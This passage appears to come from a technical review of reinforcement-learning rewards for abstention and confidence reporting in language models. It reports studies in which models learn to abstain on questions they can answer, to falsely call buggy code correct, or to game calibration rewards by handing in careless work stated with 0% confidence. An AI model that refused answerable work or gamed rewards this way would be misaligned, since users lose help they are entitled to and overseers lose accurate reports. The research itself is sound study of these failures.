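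The KL penalty also has an upper limit. For a model that began by answering 88% of the time, always abstaining has a divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, which subtracts 0.02 points at β = 0.01. If four fifths of the questions are hard and one fifth are easy, answering all of them loses about 2.4 points per question, so always abstaining scores far better even after the KL penalty. Using figures based on a public leaderboard, Che and colleagues calculate that the original model would score higher than one that always abstains only if β exceeded a threshold between 0.04 and 0.14, depending on how often the model answers at the start. Typical values of β are between 0.001 and 0.05.

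None of this would silence the easy questions if each had its own v. The hard questions would push their own values down, the easy ones would push theirs up, and the model would end up close to Chow's rule. But a model uses the same parameters for every question. In Che and colleagues' simplified version,

v = c₀ + c₄ × φ,

where φ is a signal between 0 and 1 that reflects how the model sees the question, and c₀ and c₄ are the same for all questions. The hard questions push c₀ down, which lowers the chance of answering everywhere. The model can still separate easy questions from hard ones by increasing the size of c₄, but because φ can't go beyond 0 or 1, it needs a large c₄ to make up for a very low c₀. By then the training signal is so weak that c₄ grows very slowly.

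The average reward rises during the collapse. In the example, it starts at about −2 points per question, reaches −0.02 when the model answers 1% of questions, and keeps rising towards zero. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. A developer who watches only the reward sees what looks like steady learning. But the model gets almost no practice at answering, so it can't recover by becoming more accurate.

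In theory, the model can recover. As c₄ grows, the few answers it still gives are increasingly to easy questions, so the average value of an answer eventually becomes positive and the chance of answering starts to rise. But the time this takes increases exponentially with how large c₄ must become.

An entropy bonus, another common safeguard, rewards a model for keeping its choices varied, but it doesn't help because its effect contains the same vanishing factor. Reversing the KL divergence, so that it averages over the original model's outputs instead of the current model's, would prevent the model from abstaining every time. The original model often answers, so the penalty for never answering would be infinite. Developers don't normally use this form.

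### How GRPO can turn any penalty into a penalty of 1

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, creates a separate problem once answers are rare. Suppose that seven of eight rollouts abstain and score 0, and one gives a wrong answer and scores −λ. The group mean is −λ/8 and the standard deviation is λ√7/8. The wrong answer's advantage is

(−λ + λ/8) / (λ√7/8) = −√7,

or about −2.65, whatever the value of λ. If the single answer is correct, the same calculation gives +2.65. In a group of size G the two advantages are −√(G − 1) and +√(G − 1). A penalty of 9 and a penalty of 1 therefore train the model in exactly the same way, and the answer threshold moves to 50%.

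If the model would get a question right 60% of the time and λ = 4.5, an answer loses 1.2 points on average, so the designer wants the model to abstain. But when only one rollout in a group answers, that answer's average advantage is 0.6 × 2.65 − 0.4 × 2.65, or +0.53, so GRPO trains the model to answer more often. Once several rollouts in each group answer, the penalty takes effect again and makes answering less likely. Che and colleagues calculate that, if questions didn't share parameters, the chance of answering such a question would settle at a level on the order of 1/G, which depends mainly on the group size G and very little on the penalty the designer chose to control abstention.

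The distortion doesn't occur if the designer sets the penalty to 1, as Wei and colleagues did. It also doesn't occur with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division, and this may be partly why Mohamadi and colleagues' models responded to penalties of different sizes.

DAPO, the variant that discards groups with identical rewards and samples new ones, doesn't prevent the collapse. When the chance of answering is 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. DAPO keeps sampling until it finds the rare groups with an answer, so each training step has a stronger effect but needs many more rollouts. Che and colleagues show that the expected effect of the reward per rollout is the same as with ordinary GRPO.

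### Silent within ten steps

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA with λ = 4.5. They chose the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. The model had a 15–35% chance of being right on 80% of the questions and at least a 90% chance on the other 20%. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure its exact chance of answering. The training method subtracted an average but didn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion couldn't have caused the result.

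The researchers then measured the model on 500 easy questions it had not seen in training. In all three runs, the median chance of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps, and to 0.00002 or less by step 8,000. When forced to answer, the model was right 94–97% of the time throughout training, so it had not forgotten the answers. For more than 430 of the 500 questions in each run, 256 forced answers established with 95% confidence that the chance of being right was still above the 82% threshold.

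In a control experiment, the researchers repeated each run with the same random choices but removed the effect of the hard questions' rewards, while keeping their KL penalty. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check, so the losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient was exactly zero and the KL penalty's was below 0.0000000002, compared with a reward gradient of 108 in the control.

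The reward curve was as misleading as the theory predicts. In two of the three runs, the average reward rose over the first stretch of training, and in the third, the model collapsed before that stretch ended.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, was initially more cautious. When offered the chance to abstain, it answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median chance of answering also collapsed by step 10 and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943 it began to answer again, and the median returned to 1.0. The mean recovered only to 0.65, so the model still abstained on many questions it could answer. In the control, the same model reached a median of 0.93 within ten steps and then 1.0. The late recovery fits the theory, but Che and colleagues ran this size only once, and a developer with a smaller training budget would have stopped long before step 6,310.

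The experiment used automatic grading, which can make answering look worse than it is. Che and colleagues checked 3,600 graded answers by hand and found that the grader often rejected correct answers to the hard questions because of their wording. True accuracy on those questions was about 30–35%, compared with the measured 23%. Average accuracy over the whole training set was still only about 46%, well below the threshold, so the grading errors didn't change the conclusion.

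### Which training runs are at risk?

According to Che and colleagues, three conditions together produce the collapse. First, answering every question must lose points on average, meaning the model's average chance of success is below the answer threshold. Second, the questions must share a limited internal signal, so that training the model not to answer one question affects whether it answers the others. Third, the model must be able to abstain during training. In their analysis, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. Their remedy removes the third by making the model answer every question and state its confidence during training, and leaving the decision to abstain until afterward.

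The condition about average success is the easiest to check, and it fits much of the other evidence. Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold passed its average accuracy, and the Knights and Knaves models had problems at penalties where answering everything would have lost points. The condition may also explain why Wei and colleagues' rule-based grader failed. But none of those studies included a control like Che and colleagues', so it is only plausible that the hard questions made the models abstain on other questions too. Some of the abstentions were also correct under the rule.

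Hard question sets often meet this condition. When AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong answer, first appeared, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models scored below zero. Che and colleagues argue that training any of those models on such questions with a penalty of 1 would initially push it towards abstaining. The argument assumes that each model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some fixed level, which can't be confirmed from the leaderboard.

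Che and colleagues give three reasons why Wei and colleagues' success with a penalty of 1 need not contradict the theory. First, GRPO's distortion has no effect at a penalty of 1. Second, the web pages supplied with the questions may have made the model accurate enough that answering gained points on average. Third, a rising reward over an ordinary training budget can't rule out a collapse, because a collapse produces the same reward curve.

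The CRAG results with web pages support the point about accuracy, since the untrained Llama gave more right answers than wrong ones. The results without the pages are harder to reconcile with it. Qwen2.5 7B trained with the right-or-wrong reward got 35.3% right and 64.5% wrong, so answering everything would have lost points. With the three-way reward, it still answered about a third of the questions and got 74% of those right. The rising reward can't explain this either, because Wei and colleagues measured the answers directly. If they trained that model without the pages, it met the condition on average success but still abstained selectively.

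The timing of the decision may explain the difference. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, the model reasoned about the question before choosing between an answer and "I don't know", so it could learn to abstain when its reasoning failed. Che and colleagues' model had to choose with its first token, before any reasoning. They acknowledge that they haven't tested refusals in free text. They also used only one family of models, short factual questions and a training set designed so that abstaining earned more reward than answering, and their analysis leaves out some features of commercial training software, such as limits on the size of each update. Reasoning first doesn't always prevent the problem, since Granite and the λ = 20 puzzle model both wrote out their reasoning and still stopped answering.

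A developer can catch a collapse early by tracking coverage on questions the model is known to solve, and by occasionally forcing it to answer when it abstains. If coverage falls while the forced answers stay correct, the reward has trained the model to abstain on questions it can answer. Che and colleagues' smaller model lost almost all its coverage in ten steps, so checking every few hundred steps would have been too late to prevent the collapse.

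## Can the reward for abstaining follow what the model is able to do?

Three methods published in 2026 replace the fixed abstention credit with one that varies with an estimate of what the model can do. BAPO and TIAR take the estimate from the model's other rollouts on the same question, and AWA-RL takes it from an earlier checkpoint.

### Paying for abstention only when no rollout is right

In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) first measured what accuracy-only training does to a search agent, a model that looks up passages before it answers. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ReSearch, a version of it that other researchers had trained with GRPO to give correct answers. They prompted both models to write "I DON'T KNOW" if they couldn't solve a question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 18.75% of questions and ReSearch on 3.65%. The test had only 80 questions, so abstentions fell from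 15 to 3. Right answers rose from 33 to 41, and wrong answers from 32 to 36.

Liu and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on 5,000 questions that each require several facts. They added a credit of 0.5 for abstaining, but only when no rollout in the group was right. The model still learned to abstain on hard questions instead of working on them, and its accuracy improved less than with the accuracy reward alone. Early in training, a group without a right answer may only mean that the model hasn't had enough practice.

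BAPO (Boundary-Aware Policy Optimization) keeps the restricted credit but limits when it applies. In the first stage of training, the credit is off unless abstentions fall below 5% of responses. The second stage starts when validation accuracy has not improved for about five steps. The credit is then on, except for questions where the number of different answers is at least half the number of rollouts. Liu and colleagues treat that much variety as a sign that the model is still exploring. If a group of rollouts contains no right answer, the software samples again, up to twice, and stops when it gets a right answer or an "I don't know".

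The table shows how the 3-billion-parameter model did without some of these rules. The figures are averages over four question sets.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward only | 45.1% | 54.9% | 0% |
| Full BAPO | 44.8% | 38.4% | 16.8% |
| Without the variety rule | 43.3% | 36.3% | 20.4% |
| Without the variety rule or the early suspension | 37.8% | 27.0% | 35.2% |
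| 0.5 for every abstention | 30.6% | 16.3% | 53.1% |

With full BAPO, the model abstained on about 17 questions per hundred and lost almost no correct answers. Without the variety rule and the early suspension, it abstained on another 18 questions per hundred and lost 7 correct answers. The early suspension seems to matter more, since removing the variety rule alone changed little.

Turning the credit off completely in the first stage also failed. The model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. Its accuracy was only 40.7%. Turning the credit on whenever abstentions fell below 20% or 30%, instead of 5%, also gave lower accuracy than full BAPO.

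Larger models lost slightly more accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, average accuracy was 51.7% under the accuracy reward and 50.5% under BAPO, while the share of given answers that were right rose from 51.7% to 57.8%. At 14 billion, accuracy fell from 56.6% to 54.0%, and the share of given answers that were right rose from 56.6% to 65.7%.

Liu and colleagues summarise such results in a reliability score, which was 9.7% higher under BAPO for the 7-billion model. The score is

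(1 − abstention rate) × precision + abstention rate × accuracy,

where precision is the share of given answers that are right. The first term equals accuracy, so the whole score is just accuracy × (1 + abstention rate). It can therefore rise even when some of the new abstentions replace correct answers.

To check more directly whether the BAPO model abstained on the right questions, Liu and colleagues gave the accuracy-trained model five attempts at each question that the BAPO model declined. It failed on 75–77% of them, depending on model size. So about a quarter of the BAPO model's abstentions were on questions that the same base model, when trained for accuracy, could solve at least some of the time.

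### TIAR and the credit 1 − 2p̂

BAPO only checks whether a group contains a right answer. TIAR (Trajectory-Informed Advantage Reweighting) uses the share of attempts that succeed. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from the three-way reward with a penalty of 1 and estimate the success chance as

p̂ = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers),

counted over the group's rollouts, leaving out the abstentions. An abstention avoids an expected loss of 1 − p̂ and gives up an expected gain of p̂. Pan and colleagues set the credit to the difference:

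(1 − p̂) − p̂ = 1 − 2p̂.

The credit is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

The threshold for abstaining is still 50%, although Pan and colleagues present this reward as an improvement on the fixed 50% threshold of the three-way reward. Answering has an expected score of 2p̂ − 1, which is lower than the 1 − 2p̂ for abstaining exactly when p̂ is below 0.5. The new credit doubles the difference between the two scores, so it trains the model more strongly to abstain when p̂ is below 0.5 and to answer when it is above.

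GRPO compares every rollout with the group average, so adding this credit directly to the reward for abstentions would raise the average on a hard question and lower the advantage of a rare correct answer. TIAR therefore computes the advantages with the ordinary three-way reward, then adds the credit, 1 − 2p̂, to the advantages of the abstentions. In a group with one right answer, three wrong answers and four abstentions, p̂ is 0.25 and the credit is 0.5.

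| Rollout | Ordinary three-way reward | Credit inside the reward | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) | +1.89 | +1.26 | +1.89 |
| Abstention (4) | +0.38 | +0.63 | +0.88 |
| Wrong (3) | −1.13 | −1.26 | −1.13 |

Pan and colleagues tested both versions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained on 656 questions from CRAG. Putting the credit inside the reward lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3%. Adding it afterwards kept accuracy within about 0.1 percentage points of its level under the ordinary three-way reward.

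The evidence that TIAR improves abstention is weak. On AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions that have no proper answer, it had a higher F1 score than the three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were justified. Pan and colleagues claim the best score in five of six categories, but that count includes ties and uses the better of two models in each category. Each result comes from a single training run. Adding 0.3 times the credit gave worse results than adding all of it or none. Nothing in the derivation explains that pattern, so it may be due to chance.

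### AWA-RL and a credit measured before training

AWA-RL (Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning) doesn't estimate ability from the rollouts it is scoring. In Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, a checkpoint that had not learned to abstain first attempts every training question, and its success rate on each one, p₀, then stays fixed. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention starts with the credit

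1 − p₀^γ.

The exponent γ, which Zhang and colleagues call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. Lowering it reduces the credit. Success rates below 5% count as 5%, so the credit stays below 1 even on questions the checkpoint always failed.

| Checkpoint's success rate p₀ | Credit, γ = 1 | Credit, γ = 0.5 | Credit, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
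| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Answer threshold if ability hasn't changed | 50% | 38% | 25% |

The thresholds in the last row use the real success chance, and they fit the model's choices between answering and abstaining better than Zhang and colleagues' comparison of p₀^γ with 1 − p₀^γ. Whenever γ is below 1, p₀^γ is higher than the real success chance. At γ = 0.2 it is at least 0.55, so by their comparison the model should answer every question, but it abstained on 19–25% of the test questions.

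The second part of AWA-RL is a penalty on excessive abstention. The software averages 1 − p₀^γ over each batch of questions and treats the result as the expected abstention rate. If the model abstains more often than that, the credit falls for every question in the batch, and if it abstains less often, the credit rises. For example, if the expected rate is 25%, a question with a starting credit of 0.24 earns less than 0.24 when the model abstains on more than a quarter of the batch.

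| Share of the batch's rollouts that abstain | Credit for abstaining on this question |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 12.5% | 0.62 |
| 25% | 0.24 |
| 50% | −0.17 |
| 100% | −1.00 |

Zhang and colleagues smooth the abstention rate over successive batches and adjust the credit for abstaining in steps, so that random variation doesn't keep changing it.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a search agent with a group size of 16. Some runs started from the original model, and others started after it had been trained on 5,000 successful examples from a stronger model. The results below compare AWA-RL with fixed credits on three question sets.

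| Starting point | Abstention credit | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | Fixed, 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| No worked examples | Fixed, 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| No worked examples | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| Worked examples | Fixed, 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Worked examples | Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Worked examples | AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
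| Worked examples | AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

Without worked examples, a fixed credit of only 0.05 made the model stop answering, while AWA-RL kept it answering three quarters of the questions. The batch penalty is probably the main reason for this difference. At γ = 0.2, the starting credit is above 0.05 for any question that the checkpoint solved less than about three quarters of the time. If a fixed 0.05 was enough to make the model stop answering, those starting credits would probably have done the same without the penalty. Zhang and colleagues' main comparisons vary the courage factor but not the penalty, so they don't confirm that the penalty is the main reason.

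With worked examples, the fixed credit didn't cause a collapse, and AWA-RL's advantage was small. At γ = 0.25, the AWA-RL model abstained about as often as the model with a fixed credit of 0.2 and got about two more questions right per hundred. A developer whose model can already do the task reasonably well has to decide whether that gain is worth running the checkpoint on the whole training set.

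### How each estimate can fail

BAPO's estimate depends on how often the model tries to answer. If every rollout abstains, none is correct, so BAPO's condition is met and every abstention earns 0.5. Because the rewards are then identical, training on that question neither strengthens nor reverses the abstentions.

The drift begins earlier because fewer attempts mean a lower chance that at least one succeeds. The table shows the chance of success below which GRPO trains the model to abstain, for a group of eight responses with BAPO's credit switched on and answers that are either right or wrong.

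| Rollouts that answer | Rollouts that abstain | Model learns to abstain if its success chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 22% |
| 4 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 6 | 35% |
| 1 | 7 | 50% |

A model with a 30% chance of solving a question therefore learns to answer while most of its rollouts answer, and to abstain once most of them abstain. Changing the credit from 0.5 to another positive number would not help, because BAPO gives it only in groups where the other rollouts are wrong, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation then cancels the effect of its size. The extra sampling gives little protection because it stops at the first "I don't know", before the model has shown whether it could find the answer.

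TIAR's estimate doesn't drift this way, because p̂ leaves out the abstentions. But it is very noisy when few rollouts attempt an answer. If only one of eight rollouts answers, p̂ is either 0 or 1, and TIAR adds either 1 or −1 to the advantage of each of the seven abstentions. If no rollout answers, p̂ is undefined, and TIAR makes no adjustment. The abstentions all score 0, so here too the model learns nothing.

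A frozen estimate avoids these problems because nothing the model does in training can change p₀. But it goes out of date as the model improves. Suppose the checkpoint solved a question 5% of the time and the model now solves it 40% of the time. At γ = 0.2, the starting credit is still 0.45, so abstaining scores better than answering.

The batch penalty can make this worse because its expected abstention rate also comes from the old success rates. If the model becomes able to answer nearly everything and rarely abstains, its abstention rate falls below the expected rate, and the software raises the credit towards 1. An occasional "I don't know" then earns almost as much as a correct answer. A developer could avoid this by measuring the success rates again during training, with abstention forbidden. The penalty also has to act before every rollout abstains, because they would then all score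 −1 and GRPO would again have no difference to learn from.

### When an unchecked claim pays better than trying

All three methods adjust the credit for abstaining, but none has a rule for how high it can safely go. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) derives such a rule for a broader class of rewards, in which a grader can check one kind of response but must reward another without checking it.

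In their code-review task, for example, the model reads a Python function and answers either "correct" or "buggy". To earn a reward for "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program then checks. Tests can't prove that a function is right, so the grader rewards every "correct" answer without checking it, even when the function is buggy and the answer is a false success.

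Let b be the payoff for the unchecked verdict, r the payoff for an attempt that passes the check, and p the chance that an attempt passes. An attempt earns pr on average and the unchecked verdict earns b. In any group containing both, GRPO therefore favours attempts on average if

pr/b > 1.

With the three-way reward, "I don't know" is the verdict that no checker verifies. Adding λ to all three scores gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ, and the condition becomes the usual threshold for answering. Too high a payoff for the unchecked verdict trains the model to falsely claim inability here, whereas in code review it trains the model to falsely claim success.

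Chow's rule describes the best choice for one input. Bottman and Oblomkov used the same comparison to predict how a whole training run ends, with p measured once on the starting model. They tested it in seven settings: two code models, four versions of a logic task and one abstention task. No run that started with pr/b above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as attempting 20% or fewer of the test items. Some runs that started just below 1 also avoided collapse.

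### Abstaining on problems the model always solved

For the abstention task, Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Before training, 70.1% of its answers were right, so answering everything breaks even when the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They chose two penalties below this value and two above it, trained for 100 steps and tested each model on 500 new problems.

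| Error penalty λ | Answer threshold | Average score from answering everything, at the start | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | +0.53 | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | +0.14 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | −0.18 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | −2.10 | 99% or more (both runs) |

At the highest penalty, the models abstained even on every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight samples. Their chance of solving many of those problems must have been above the 90% threshold, so abstaining lowered their score and also withheld right answers. As in the collapses under a fixed reward, losing points on some problems had stopped the models from answering others.

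The run at 2.93 began below the break-even point but still answered 94% of the problems. Within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it answered had risen above the 75% threshold, so answering had become worthwhile. Dropping the hard problems can't be the only reason, because accuracy also rose to 79% in both runs at the lowest penalty, where the models hardly abstained. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached 80% in one run and 77% in the other, still below the 90% threshold, and the models stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

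The models that kept answering were not very selective about which problems they answered. At a penalty of 2.93, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight samples, and on 1% of the rest. At the two lower penalties, the models answered most of the problems on which their original success rate was below the threshold. The average success rate predicted whether a run would collapse, but avoiding collapse did not mean that the model abstained on the right problems.

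### Random pay as a control

Bottman and Oblomkov describe a run just below the threshold as a race between two changes. Unchecked verdicts increasingly replace attempts, while the remaining attempts become more accurate. The model recovers if pr/b rises above 1 before the attempts disappear.

They tested this with a control called the lottery, where an attempt earned r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate. The average reward at the start was the same as with the checker, but the lottery gave the model no reason to improve its attempts. The task was to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The grader rewarded "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only with a correct list of everything that does follow.

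At a starting pr/b of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell at first but then recovered, and they ended up giving the honest verdict on 68–85% of underivable statements. All four lottery runs collapsed. With the checker, the success rate of attempts rose from 77% to 86–87%, which raised pr/b to at least 1.06. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the checker survived and two ended between survival and collapse, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

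Bottman and Oblomkov didn't run the lottery on the abstention task. The recovery at a penalty of 2.93 fits the same explanation, but it was observed in one run without a control.

### Paying too much for attempts

Raising r, which might be expected to keep a model trying, caused a different error on the code task. Answering "correct" is a false success only when the function is buggy, but the model uses much the same internal signal to choose its verdict on buggy and working functions. Training it to say "buggy" more often on buggy functions therefore also affects its verdicts on working ones.

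The working functions affect the early steps too. They train the model to say "correct", and this carries over to buggy functions. Bottman and Oblomkov show that a training step makes the model more honest on buggy functions when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ.

Here p̃ is the success rate weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both verdicts, and κ is the pull from the working functions relative to the push from the buggy ones. κ shrinks as the model settles on its verdicts for the working functions. A run that starts between 1 and 1 + κ therefore tends to move towards false success before it recovers. At a pr/b of 1.25, one code model identified none of the buggy functions by step 30 and only 39% of them by step 100.

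At high payoffs, the push from the buggy functions outweighs the pull from the working ones. From measurements on the starting models, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that this would happen when pr/b exceeded about 2.2. They trained each of two code models once below this ceiling and once above it.

| Share of working functions called correct | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80% | 74% |
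| After 100 steps, pr/b = 2 | 79% | 78% |
| After 100 steps, pr/b = 3 | 45% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models called about 90% of buggy functions buggy, which would look excellent on a test without working functions.

The abstention experiment couldn't show such a ceiling because every GSM8K problem has an answer. If the training set included unanswerable questions, "I don't know" would be the right response to those, and the same analysis predicts that too much reward for answering would make the model answer them anyway. Bottman and Oblomkov haven't tested this.

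### Generous first, strict later

If practice raises the success rate, a developer can begin with a reward that strongly favours attempts and reduce that advantage as the model improves. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest lowering r relative to b only if pr/b would stay above 1 at the model's current success rate.

They tried this on two versions of the logic task. On the easier one, they trained a model at a ratio of 3 for 100 steps, then cut the ratio to 0.95, calculated from the original success rate. By then the success rate had risen from 77% to 87%, so the actual ratio after the cut was 1.06. At every later test, the model gave the honest verdict on at least 89% of underivable statements. Models trained at the lower ratio from the start fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

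On the harder version, the first phase rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. After the cut, three runs stayed at 67% or above and ended at 78–82%. Three runs that used the stricter reward from the start fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. Part of the difference may be due to training length, since the models that went through the generous first phase trained for longer in total (360 steps against 160 on the harder task). At each difficulty level, all the runs after the cut started from the same model, trained in the generous phase.

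BAPO follows the same order by suspending the credit early on, and KARL, another 2026 method, also follows it. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, KARL lets the model explore before a separate stage teaches it when to abstain, because its developers found that a fixed three-way reward locked in early over-abstention. BAPO changes stage when validation accuracy stops rising, but the model may still not be accurate enough for the new reward. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite *Training language models to fail gracefully* (2026), which keeps the reward for a safe fallback at a fixed multiple of the model's running success rate, so the reward adjusts continuously.

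With the three-way reward, the generous-then-strict schedule would start with a low error penalty and raise it as accuracy improves. In the GSM8K experiment, accuracy rose from about 70% to 79% at the lowest penalty, which would raise the break-even penalty from 2.3 to about 3.8. A developer who wanted a penalty of 9 would have to wait until the model was right more than 90% of the time. If the model never got that accurate on a task, the developer would have to train on easier questions or accept a lower answer threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov haven't tried the schedule on abstention, and their largest model had 3.8 billion parameters.

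## Is it better to train a confidence report than an "I don't know"?

With a fixed or adjustable abstention credit, the model decides during training whether to answer, and once it stops answering it gets no more practice. Developers can instead make the model attempt every task and state the probability that its result is right. After training, software replaces the result with "I don't know" if this probability is below the answer threshold.

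A single model can then serve users with different needs. A result with a stated confidence of 80% passes the thresholds for error penalties of 1 (50%) and 3 (75%), but not for a penalty of 9 (90%). Reinforced Hesitation worked best with a separately trained model for each penalty. But the quality of the software's decisions depends on how accurate the model's stated probabilities are.

### The Brier score

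To train a model to state honest probabilities, a developer needs a proper scoring rule. The most common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome Y, which is 1 for a right result and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (q − Y)².

This is the quadratic rule reversed, so lower is better. Suppose the airline agent's attempts succeed 60% of the time. If it states 90% confidence, its score is 0.01 after a success and 0.81 after a failure, which averages 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Other confidence levels give these averages.

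| Stated confidence | 0% | 30% | 60% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The true figure gives the best score. For any success chance p, the average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on what the model states, and it is zero when q equals p.

### Why the Brier score needs a reward for being right

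The second term, p(1 − p), depends on the model's ability. It is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends. An honest model that solves a problem 30% of the time therefore has an average score of 0.21, which it can improve by getting either much better or worse. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets a perfect score of 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that larger models may exploit rewards for calibration alone in this way. That would give agents another way to give up, by handing in careless work and honestly stating 0% confidence.

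The repair is to add α points for a correct result. An honest model's expected reward is then

αp − p(1 − p) = (α − 1)p + p².

The table shows this reward for three values of α.

| Success chance p | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

As p increases, the reward changes at the rate α − 1 + 2p. Without a correctness reward (α = 0), this rate is negative when p is below one half. At α = 1 it is positive except at p = 0, and above 1 it is always positive. Che and colleagues therefore recommend a weight above 1, and they used 2 in their experiments.

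The choice between α = 1 and α = 2 matters most on hard tasks. At α = 1, a result with a stated confidence of 0% earns nothing whether it is right or wrong, so once a model has learned to state 0%, getting more results right doesn't raise its reward. At α = 2, a right result still earns a point.

A penalty for effort widens the gap. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 points for an honest attempt and zero for a careless one that always fails. At α = 1, an honest attempt is worthwhile only if p² exceeds 0.1, which requires a success chance above 32%. At α = 2 the threshold is 9%, or 17% if the developer doubles the effort penalty to match the larger reward. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, it is 10%.

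Not every proper scoring rule can be fixed this way. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that honestly reports a 10% chance of success loses 0.33 points on average and gains 0.1 from a correctness reward of 1, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores better. Damani and colleagues show that no finite correctness reward removes this problem at every success chance, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

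### The same questions, with answering compulsory

Che and colleagues trained their two Qwen2.5 models with α = 2 on the same mixture of questions that had led them to withhold answers under the three-way reward. In three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. Stating 50% every time would score 0.25, so this model's probabilities were still not very informative. The single run at 7 billion parameters ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

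A model keeps learning to report its confidence where it stopped learning when to answer. Under the three-way reward, the push towards answering fades as the model answers less often. The push on a stated probability q is 2(p − q), where p is the true probability of being correct, so it is strongest when q is furthest from p.

Che and colleagues also compared the two approaches in a simulation with an error penalty of 4.5. When the simulated model had a strong internal signal of difficulty, the ideal policy would have answered 46.9% of the questions. The model trained to report its confidence answered 44.2% and earned 97% of the available score, while the one trained on the three-way reward answered none.

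The scoring rule has to distinguish 10% confidence from 40% during training, even if the deployed system turns both into "I don't know". When Che and colleagues gave all reports below the threshold the same score, the stated confidence drifted onto the threshold. They varied the strength of the penalty that keeps the parameters near their starting values, and the decisions were equally good or worse at every strength they tested.

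### RLCR

Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), uses α = 1. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of what could be wrong, and states its confidence. A right answer at 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each requiring facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence. The table compares RLCR with a reward for correctness alone on accuracy, calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and accuracy) and AUROC (here, how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones).

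| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

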